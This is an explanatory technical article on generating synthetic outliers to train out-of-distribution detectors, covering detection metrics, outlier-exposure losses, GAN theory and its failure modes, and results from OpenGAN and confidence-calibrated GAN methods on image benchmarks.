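# Synthetic outlier generation for out-of-distribution detection

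## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why train on synthetic outliers?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer instead of guessing. The training data come from a distribution whose density $p_{\text{in}}$ is high for typical inputs and low or zero elsewhere. Data from this distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD), which a detector should reject. Developers usually have plenty of ID data but few or no OOD examples. One remedy is to train on synthetic outliers, which are generated inputs, or generated vectors of a network's internal features, that stand in for OOD data.

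CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, from airplanes to trucks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives an apple as an example of what lies outside it. A CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten numbers, called logits, for each picture, and a function called softmax turns them into ten probabilities that sum to one. The classifier therefore has to label the apple as a bird, a truck or another of the ten classes, and the probability it assigns to that label can be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) gives a more dangerous example, a driving system that confidently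 labels a helicopter on the road as one of the objects it knows.

Several neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem. In open-set recognition, researchers hold back some classes of a dataset and test whether a model can spot them. Novelty detection treats all the training data as a single normal class, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal samples in it. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers often use the names interchangeably and that methods from one field could be used in the others more than they are.

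### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector reduces each input to a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability as the score and rejects an input if its score is below the threshold. The baseline works better than one would expect from the 91% figure, because detection depends on whether OOD inputs score lower than ID inputs, and they often do, even when both score high.

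Softmax does throw information away, though. Adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall size of the logits never reaches the score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the energy,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)},$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ out of $K$. Low energy indicates familiar data. In one pair of images they show, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number get softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

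The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random ID sample gets a more in-distribution score than a random OOD sample, with ties counting half; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD samples that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID samples, so lower is better. Suppose higher scores mean more in-distribution, twenty ID images score 0.35 (one image), 0.60 (nine) and 0.90 (ten), and four OOD images score 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. The ID image has the higher score in 20 + 20 + 19 + 10 = 69 of the 80 ID–OOD pairs, so AUROC is about 86%.

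Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, which matters when comparing their results. Liu and colleagues count ID samples as positive, as does Du, which gives the FPR95 just described. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD samples as positive. So do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, where FPR95 is the share of ID samples falsely flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of four outliers means catching all four, so the threshold has to rise above 0.80, which also flags half of the ID images. The same detector then has an FPR95 of 50% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same under either convention. AUPR (the area under the curve of precision against recall) changes with the convention and also depends on how common the positive class is.

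Results depend even more on which OOD data the tester picks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues classify CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. Near-OOD data are the harder test. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022), a single CIFAR-10 detector accepted 9.6% of house numbers and 54% of CIFAR-100 images. OOD test sets also need to be checked for in-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR, since a detector would have been right to accept them.

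### Outlier exposure and its losses

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, trains a detector on ID data together with an auxiliary set of real outliers. For their small-image classifiers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. The training objective adds one term to the ordinary one:

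$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,[\text{classification loss}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,[\text{outlier loss}],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. The auxiliary outliers must differ from the ones in the test. An earlier version of OpenOOD let the two share categories, which, as Zhang and colleagues admit, turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Synthetic outliers can take the place of the real ones without any change to the objective, and three versions of the outlier loss are in common use.

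For classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues train the model to give every class equal probability on an outlier. The loss on an outlier is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)$, where $p_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. It is smallest when every class gets $1/K$, which gives a loss of about 2.30 with ten classes. An outlier that gets 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. Lee, Lee and colleagues had already used the same loss, up to a constant, in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017).

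An energy margin works on the logits instead. Liu and colleagues penalise ID samples with energy above a level $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below a level $m_{\text{out}}$, in both cases by the square of the shortfall:

$$\max(0,\,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}}))^2.$$

With $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$, an ID image at energy −20 costs 9 and an outlier at −11 costs 36. To open a gap, $m_{\text{in}}$ has to lie below $m_{\text{out}}$. (The search ranges printed in the paper have it the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

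A binary loss is the most direct of the three. The network outputs a score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means ID, and training minimises $-\log D$ on ID samples and $-\log(1-D)$ on outliers. A close variant gives the classifier one extra class for everything unknown. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses this variant with outliers from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

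### What a binary detector learns

The binary loss has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on the outliers. Let $q$ be the density of the training outliers, and hold it fixed. With ID data and outliers in equal weight, the detector maximises

$$\int \big[\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

If $D$ can be any function at all, its value at one point puts no constraint on its value at another, so each point is a separate problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_{\text{in}}/D = q/(1-D)$, and hence

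$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+q(x)}.$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved the same result for the case where $q$ is the output of a generator network.

Suppose that at some point the ID density is $p_{\text{in}}=0.02$ and the outlier density is $q=0.08$. The best $D$ there is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$, because one in five training samples around that point is ID. If a different outlier set gives $q=0.005$ at the same point, the best $D$ rises to 0.8, even though the ID data have not changed. The detector learns a ratio between two densities, and the choice of outliers determines one of them.

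The number of outliers also affects $D$. If outliers carry twice the weight of ID data, $q$ doubles in the formula and the 0.2 falls to 0.11. In their survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) find it surprising that so many inventors of generation methods do not discuss this, since it can decide whether an input counts as an outlier. This happens when a detector has a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5. The number of outliers should not affect AUROC or FPR95, at least for an ideal detector, because $D$ rises exactly when $p_{\text{in}}/q$ rises, whatever the weights, and Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that both metrics depend only on how a score ranks inputs.

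Where both densities are zero, the expression in the integral is $0\cdot\log D + 0\cdot\log(1-D)$, which is zero for every $D$ strictly between 0 and 1, so nothing in the loss makes the network's output low there. The output depends instead on the architecture and the course of training. This applies to nearly all possible images, because the support of the ID data (the region where their density is not zero) and the support of a typical outlier set each cover only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays.

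One fix is to spread $q$ over the whole input space, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers whose support covers it. Uniform random noise meets this condition, and because its $q$ is constant, the ideal detector ranks inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$. In practice, noise works badly because a network can tell photographs from static without learning anything useful about other photographs. Models that estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ directly also have problems. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images, with an AUROC of 15.8%, where chance is 50%.

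Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the energy margin loss, at its optimum, ranks inputs exactly as the binary detector does. The uniform-probability loss gives the score $D c + (1-D)/K$, where $c$ is the top class probability that an ideal ID classifier would give and $K$ is the number of classes. With $D=0.2$, $c=0.9$ and ten classes, the score is 0.26. An input needs both a high $D$ and a clear class to score high, which makes the result a little less dependent on the choice of outliers. The difference seems to be small in practice. When they trained the methods alike on real outliers, the mean FPR95 over five settings was 19.5% for the uniform-probability loss and 18.9% for a binary detector that shared its network with the classifier. A plain classifier that had seen no outliers had a mean FPR95 of 60.8%. The choice of outliers therefore probably matters more than the choice of loss.

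### The case for generating outliers

Real outliers are rare almost by definition, and Steinbuss and Böhm point out that they can differ from normal data in endless ways. Du adds that the space of possible OOD inputs is so large that collecting and labelling a fair sample of it is prohibitively expensive. Large public datasets can also become unavailable. 80 Million Tiny Images was the default outlier set for years, but its creators withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive pictures in it.

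Training on real outliers may also fail to help a detector recognize other kinds. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as its only outliers. At a threshold that kept 95% of ID images, its detection rate for house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but its rate for scenes from LSUN, a dataset not used in training, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. A generator could in principle produce outliers wherever the detector needs them, in any quantity and without human labeling.

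Hendrycks and colleagues responded to the same problem by proposing a broader set of real images, which is easy to download for photographs. Their approach is strong for everyday photographs and ordinary text, but much weaker for medical scans or sensor readings, where nobody has a web-sized pool of varied abnormal cases. The argument for synthesis seems strongest there. Whether generated outliers match real ones when both are available has to be tested experimentally.

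Generation can go wrong in three ways, and the formula for $D$ accounts for each of them.

Outliers are too easy if $q$ sits far from the ID data, because any boundary in the wide gap between them satisfies the loss. Lee and colleagues showed this in two dimensions with two clusters of ID points and 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed confident well outside the clusters. Confining the same number to a square 40 units wide made it confident only near the clusters, and its confidence was low even across the rest of the larger square, where there had been no outliers. They acknowledge that more outliers would have fixed the problem in the wide square, but in a space with thousands of dimensions no feasible number is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem with real images. When they made outliers by adding noise to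 images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new kinds of OOD data.

**Outliers that cover too little.** The detector learns nothing about regions where both $q$ and the ID density are zero. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of coverage with real outliers, by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. Average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with thirty, and adding more barely helped. Outliers close to the ID data don't remove the need for variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the hardest outliers, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of plain noise got slightly worse.

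**Outliers that overlap the ID data** teach the detector to reject normal inputs. Where $p_{\text{in}}=0.5$ and there are no outliers, the best $D$ is 1. Adding outliers there at density 1.5 lowers it to 0.25. Methods that generate feature vectors run this risk if the network's features do not separate normal from abnormal inputs, a weakness that *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) raises about an earlier method of that type. Moving outliers closer to the ID data fixes the problem of easy outliers but makes overlap more likely. If $q$ equals $p_{\text{in}}$ everywhere, which is the goal of the classic generative adversarial game, $D$ is one half everywhere and the detector is useless.

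## Why does a classic generative adversarial network not produce outliers?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to imitate a set of data, so the better the training goes, the fewer outliers the generator makes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and its opponent, the discriminator, to the police. Competition improves both until the fakes are indistinguishable from real money. A well-trained generator is therefore useful for making new samples that resemble the data, but not for making outliers to train a detector.

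### The game and its solution

The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample, real or generated, and outputs its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. A single quantity, $V$, serves as the objective for both:

$$\min_G \max_D\; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

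The discriminator raises $V$ by giving real samples values near 1 and generated samples values near 0. The generator does not affect the first term, and it lowers the second by producing samples to which $D$ gives high values. Because the minimum is outside the maximum, the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is then optimized against it.

Let $p_G$ be the density of the generator's samples. For any given $G$, the discriminator faces the binary problem of the previous section with $p_G$ in the place of $q$, so its best reply is $D^*=p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+p_G)$. Putting this reply back into $V$ leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

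$$C(G)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_G}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{p_G}\!\left[\log\frac{p_G}{p_{\text{in}}+p_G}\right].$$

Now let $m=(p_{\text{in}}+p_G)/2$ be the average of the two densities. Both denominators equal $2m$, so each term contributes $-\log 2$, and what remains is

$$C(G)=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{in}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,m).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/m)]$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two KL terms, which gives

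$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{in}},p_G).$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. The generator's objective therefore ranges from $-\log 4\approx-1.39$ at best to 0 at worst. Suppose there are only two kinds of input, A and B, and that 80% of the ID data are A, while the generator produces 20% A and 80% B. The best $D$ is 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, which gives $V\approx-1.00$ and a divergence of about 0.19. If the generator switches to 80% A, the best $D$ becomes 0.5 on both kinds and $V$ falls to −1.39. This is the minimum, and a generator reaches it only when $p_G=p_{\text{in}}$.

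### What the theorem makes unique

The optimal distribution $p_G$ is unique, apart from differences on sets of probability zero, but more than one map $G$ can produce it. For example, if both the noise and the data follow a standard normal distribution, $G(z)=z$ and $G(z)=-z$ are both optimal, as is any other map that preserves this distribution.

When the generator is perfect, the optimal discriminator $D$ is unique only on the data, where it equals one half. Away from the data, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_G$ are both zero, so $V$ does not depend on $D$ there. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) notes in its proof that $D$ need not be defined outside the supports of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_G$, although its abstract says that $D$ equals one half "everywhere". For example, CIFAR-10 has no apple class, so an optimal discriminator for it could give every picture of an apple 0.01 or 0.99.

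Real networks have many more solutions because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. In *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks*, Meitz (2021) considers the problem essentially guaranteed to have an extremely large number of solutions, and develops methods for estimating the whole set. Biau and colleagues, who began the statistical study of GANs, had assumed a single solution, though Meitz notes that they acknowledged this was unrealistic in practice.

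### Why training may not reach the solution

The proof that training converges makes three strong assumptions: $D$ and $G$ can be any functions, the discriminator is optimal for the current $G$ at every step, and each update changes the distribution $p_G$ directly by a small amount. For a given $D$, $V$ is linear in $p_G$. Its maximum over all $D$ is therefore convex in $p_G$, so small downhill steps lead to $p_{\text{in}}$.

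In practice, training changes the weights of two networks, and $V$ is generally neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's. Goodfellow and colleagues also alternated one step for each network, because fully optimising the discriminator each time would have taken too much computation and overfitted a finite dataset. Gradient steps can fail to converge even in very simple games. For example, if one player chooses $a$ to minimise $ab$ and the other chooses $b$ to maximise it, the solution is $a=b=0$. But if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step.

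Early in GAN training, the discriminator gives generated samples a probability $D$ of being real that is close to zero, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. At $D=0.01$, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to minimise $-\log D(G(z))$, whose slope at the same point has a magnitude of 0.99. This change has a theoretical drawback, as *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) points out, because the game is no longer zero-sum.

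In mode collapse, the generator produces only a narrow range of samples. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that if a continuous discriminator $D$ stays fixed, the generator can do no better than to map every $z$ to one point where $D$ is highest. Once the discriminator learns to reject that point, the generator moves to another. In an experiment that Barnett reproduces from earlier work, a generator trained on several clusters of points in the plane produced one cluster at a time and cycled among them.

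A GAN that fails in these ways does produce samples that are not ID data, but its objective does not reward this, and training does not control where those samples fall.

### The discriminator as a detector

In theory, training a GAN on ID data and keeping only the discriminator $D$ as the score should not give a reliable outlier detector, though many researchers have hoped it would. A perfect generator supplies only normal inputs with the label "outlier", so nothing trains the final discriminator to reject unfamiliar inputs. *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2020) reports this effect in a two-dimensional simulation that moved the generated points directly instead of training a generator network. The points converged to the data, and the discriminator's output elsewhere was unpredictable.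 *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes an informal remark by Goodfellow that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator separates real data from the output of one particular generator, so he expected it to help only if that generator's samples resemble the anomalies of interest.

Some detection methods avoid the discriminator's output for this reason. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a system that reconstructs each input and has a discriminator compare the input with its reconstruction. At the solution of the game, the input and reconstruction are indistinguishable, so the discriminator does no better than chance. The system instead uses the distance between them in the discriminator's internal features as its anomaly score, which worked better than the discriminator's output in the paper's tests.

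*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that the discriminator can still detect anomalies because real generators never reach the theoretical solution. A generator with a continuous distribution cannot exactly match a finite training set, and in practice it makes visible mistakes, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves. The discriminator learns to give these low scores, and it may give real anomalies low scores too. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the detector depends on the generator's failures.

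Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, accept that a discriminator at equilibrium would be useless for detecting outliers, so they use one from earlier in training. They save the discriminator at many checkpoints and choose the one that best separates ID data from a validation set of real outliers. Neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked. Over 50 epochs, a checkpoint's accuracy at telling real from generated samples was uncorrelated with its accuracy at telling ID data from real outliers. GAN training therefore gives no sign of when to stop, so the method needs real outliers even though it seems not to.

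Kong and Ramanan call this plain GAN with a selected checkpoint OpenGAN-0. Its better version uses feature vectors from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier instead of pixels. The full OpenGAN also trains the discriminator on real outliers and weights the real and generated ones separately.

The table gives AUROC in percent for OpenGAN and for the baseline that scores inputs by their largest softmax probability. In the rows from Kong and Ramanan, OpenGAN means OpenGAN-0 on features.

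| Test | ID data | OOD data | OpenGAN | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Ramanan | six CIFAR-10 classes | the other four classes | 97.3 | 75.7 |
| Kong and Ramanan | Tiny ImageNet | four other datasets | 98.0 | 75.4 |
| Kong and Ramanan | street-scene pixels, 19 classes | pixels of other objects | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | near / far | 53.7 / 54.6 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
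| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | near / far | 66.0 / 67.9 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-200 (200 classes of larger photographs) | near / far | 59.8 / 73.2 | 83.3 / 90.1 |

The 97.3% is probably too high, because Kong and Ramanan used the same validation outliers to choose the checkpoint and to compute the reported score. Zhang and colleagues list them among the researchers who tuned their methods on test samples. The Tiny ImageNet result is more credible, because Kong and Ramanan chose the checkpoint with one outlier dataset and tested it on others. The 98.0% is the mean over the twelve pairings of different datasets. An ordinary binary classifier, trained on the same features with real outliers, averages 89.3% on those pairings. The lower score fits the weakness of narrow outlier sets, since the classifier had learned to recognise one dataset.

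On street scenes, OpenGAN-0 did slightly worse than the baseline, and its pixel version scored only 54.9%. Real outliers made a large difference, with the binary classifier reaching 86.1% and the full OpenGAN 88.5%. Generated features seem to have added a little to the real outliers but could not replace them.

In the later test by Zhang and colleagues, OpenGAN scored close to chance on CIFAR-10 and below the baseline everywhere. They too selected checkpoints with real validation outliers, from categories that did not appear in the test. OpenGAN did about as badly on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets, which include handwritten digits and house numbers. Kong and Ramanan's detector had rejected those same digits and house numbers almost perfectly with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, so harder test data cannot explain the result. The far-OOD score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over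 three training runs, which suggests that unstable training is at least part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, a GAN discriminator looks like an unreliable detector, even with real outliers to choose the checkpoint.

### A generator that avoids the data

If a perfect generator is useless for this purpose, what would a useful one produce? *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang et al., 2017) answers this for a related task, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The classifier has the $K$ real classes and one extra class for generated samples. Training rewards it for assigning labelled data to the correct class, unlabelled data to any of the $K$ real classes, and generated samples to the extra one.

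If the generator is perfect, the generated samples have the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the classifier does best by giving the extra class probability one half on all of them. Let $f_k$ be the logit of real class $k$, and set the extra class's logit to zero. The probability of the extra class is then $1/(1+\sum_k e^{f_k})$, which is one half exactly when $\sum_k e^{f_k}=1$. Any classifier can meet this condition by adding a constant, chosen separately for each input, to all $K$ real logits, which does not change the relative probabilities of the real classes. For example, a classifier that splits an image 90% to 10% between two classes can use the logits $\log 0.9$ and $\log 0.1$. A classifier that generalises badly can therefore meet the full objective as well as one that generalises well, so the generated samples don't help it find the boundaries between classes.

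Dai and colleagues instead propose a complement generator. They assume that gaps separate the regions where each class is dense in the classifier's feature space, and they enclose all these regions in a bounded convex set. The generator covers everything in the set except the dense regions.

To see why this helps, suppose the classifier puts a point from the dense region of class A into class B. On a line from that point to a labelled example of B, the logit for B is positive at both ends, say 2 and 3. Logits are linear in the features, so the logit for B is positive all along the line (2.5 at the midpoint). But the line has to cross a gap where the generator has placed samples, and training on those samples has pushed every real class's logit to zero or below. This is a contradiction, so the classifier cannot have made the mistake. The argument requires enough generated samples to fill the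 gaps, at least one labelled example in each dense region, and a classifier that separates all its training samples correctly. When Dai and colleagues built such a generator by hand for a set of two-dimensional spirals, sampling uniformly from a box and removing the points that fell on the data, the class boundaries were almost perfect.

For images, they trained the generator on a combination of three terms:

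$$\min_G\; -\mathcal{H}(p_G)+\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[h(x)]+\|\mu_G-\mu_U\|^2.$$

The first term rewards variety, measured by the entropy $\mathcal{H}$. The second penalises samples where the data density $p$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$, using a function $h(x)$ that equals $\log p(x)$ there and zero elsewhere. The third, called feature matching, keeps the average feature vector of the generated samples, $\mu_G$, close to that of the unlabelled data, $\mu_U$, so that the samples do not drift far from the data. The earlier method used feature matching alone and had produced good classifiers, but nobody could fully explain why. Dai and colleagues argue that it worked because it matches the data only weakly, so many of its samples fall outside the data distribution.

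With 1,000 labelled house numbers, the error rate fell from 6.8% with feature matching alone to 4.3% with Dai and colleagues' best model. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 16.1% to 14.4%. These gains came mostly from making the generated images more varied. The density penalty, the term closest to the theory, made almost no difference on house numbers, where the generated images were already unrealistic. On handwritten digits, it reduced the average number of errors from 85 to 80, but results varied by about ten errors between runs. Dai and colleagues did not try it on CIFAR-10.

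*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues that requiring a true complement generator is too demanding, since real data occupy a low-dimensional part of the space and the generator would have to fill nearly all the rest. According to its analysis, an imperfect generator that puts some samples between the classes is enough. In a toy problem with data in three separate discs, the trained generator neither matched the data nor covered their complement.

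Samples between the classes are probably not enough for OOD detection. A detector has to separate the known classes from everything beyond them, while a classifier only has to place boundaries among them, and Dai and colleagues' guarantee does not cover features outside their bounded set. They measured classification errors but did not test detection. Their density penalty also relies on PixelCNN++, the model that assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. A generator that follows such a model could avoid the regions where a detector most needs outliers.

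## How can a generator be trained to produce outliers near the data?

A generator can learn to produce outliers near the data if its objective balances a reward for resembling the data against a penalty for landing where the data are dense. Dai and colleagues use a separate density model for the penalty. Lee and colleagues instead use the classifier itself, reasoning that a well-trained classifier has high confidence on ID data and low confidence elsewhere, so its confidence can roughly indicate where the data lie.

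### The classifier as a guide to the data

The method starts from the uniform-probability loss on outliers, which Lee and colleagues write as a KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x))$, where $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, $P_\theta(y|x)$ is its class probabilities, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. This form subtracts the constant $\log K$, so the loss is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives a loss of 1.85. Lee and colleagues add $\beta$ times this KL term to the classification loss and call the sum the confidence loss.

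To obtain the outliers, they add the same KL term to the classic GAN objective:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x))]+\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

The new term penalizes the generator for every sample that the classifier labels confidently. If the classifier is confident only on ID data, copying that data raises the generator's loss. The other two terms are the standard GAN objective, and they pull the samples back towards the data.

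The weight $\beta$ determines whether copying the data scores better than avoiding it. Suppose the discriminator is ideal, every ID image gets the confident output above, and everything else gets a uniform one. Lower scores are better. With $\beta=1$, a generator that copies the data scores −1.39 + 1.85 = 0.46, which is worse than the 0 scored by one that avoids the data completely. With $\beta=0.5$, copying scores −0.46 and beats avoidance. In both cases, the exact optimum lies between copying and complete avoidance.

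Lee and colleagues' justification for the KL term has two weaknesses. It treats the term's exponential as an approximation of $p_{\text{in}}$, but that exponential is 6.4 for the confident output and 1 for a uniform one, so it never approaches zero where there is no data. The approximation also depends on the classifier already being unsure away from the data, which is the behavior the outliers are meant to teach it.

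They argue that the GAN terms keep samples close to the data by penalising distant ones. This penalty comes from the limits of the discriminator network, not from the objective. With an ideal discriminator, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every distribution that does not overlap the data, however far away it is. A real discriminator's output changes gradually from one input to the next, so it will often score a nearby sample higher than a remote one.

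### Three alternating updates

Lee and colleagues train the classifier and the GAN together, so that each can improve the other. The joint objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\log P_\theta(y|x)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x))]+\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

Each round of training has three updates, and each update draws a fresh batch of noise vectors $z$:

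1. The discriminator takes a gradient step upwards on $\log D(x)+\log(1-D(G(z)))$, averaged over a batch of ID data and generated samples.
2. The generator takes a step downwards on $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ plus $\beta$ times the KL term for its own samples.
3. The classifier takes a step downwards on its classification loss for labelled ID data plus $\beta$ times the KL term for generated samples.

The generator and the classifier both minimise the KL term, so the generator is trained adversarially only against the discriminator. The generator's loss does not reward inputs that fool the classifier, and it is lower for samples on which the classifier is already uncertain. The method is therefore quite different from a search for worst-case outliers.

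The joint method can cycle or diverge like any other GAN. Lee and colleagues say that it is guaranteed to converge because every step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's step raises it.

### Results on images

Lee and colleagues tested the method with VGG-13, a 13-layer convolutional network, and used the largest softmax probability as the score. The table shows 100 minus FPR95, which is the percentage of OOD images that each classifier detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In the column for real outliers, the training outliers were house numbers when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and vice versa. An asterisk marks tests on the same kind of outlier as in training.

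| ID data | OOD data | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 13.7 | 99.8* | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9* | 90.1 |
| house numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| house numbers | LSUN scenes | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

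Generated outliers helped in all six tests without noticeably reducing classification accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, they also worked better than real images of house numbers on unfamiliar OOD data, probably because house numbers are too narrow to represent scenes and everyday objects. With house numbers as the in-distribution data, real CIFAR-10 images worked slightly better than generated outliers. The case for generating outliers is therefore strongest when the available real ones differ greatly from those the detector will encounter.

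The CIFAR-10 gains are also measured against a very weak baseline. The plain classifier had an AUROC of 39.6% on Tiny ImageNet, which is worse than chance, and the joint method raised it to 72.0%. In the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a plain classifier using the same detection score averaged 88.0% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the networks and test images differ, but much of the improvement may have come from correcting an unusually poor classifier.

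The method also needed real outliers for tuning. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate. A developer with no OOD examples could not tune them this way, and the numerical example above suggests that $\beta$ matters a lot.

Samples from a classic GAN trained beforehand on the ID data also often improved detection, though never as much as samples from the new generator. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because an imperfect GAN happens to produce a few samples in low-density regions. They also tried adding a pull-away term, which penalises the generator when samples in a batch resemble each other, as measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. On CIFAR-10 this raised detection of LSUN scenes from 39.1% to 49.1% but cut detection of house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%, while AUROC rose by 2.7 to 6.4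 points on all three OOD sets. The benefit suggests that the basic generator's samples lacked variety, but Lee and colleagues considered it too small and uncertain to justify the extra complexity.

### Does the generator surround the data?

Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of GAN on two clusters of points in the plane. Samples from the classic generator filled the clusters, while samples from theirs lay along the edges. On handwritten digits, their generator's images looked less like digits, although some still resembled new digits.

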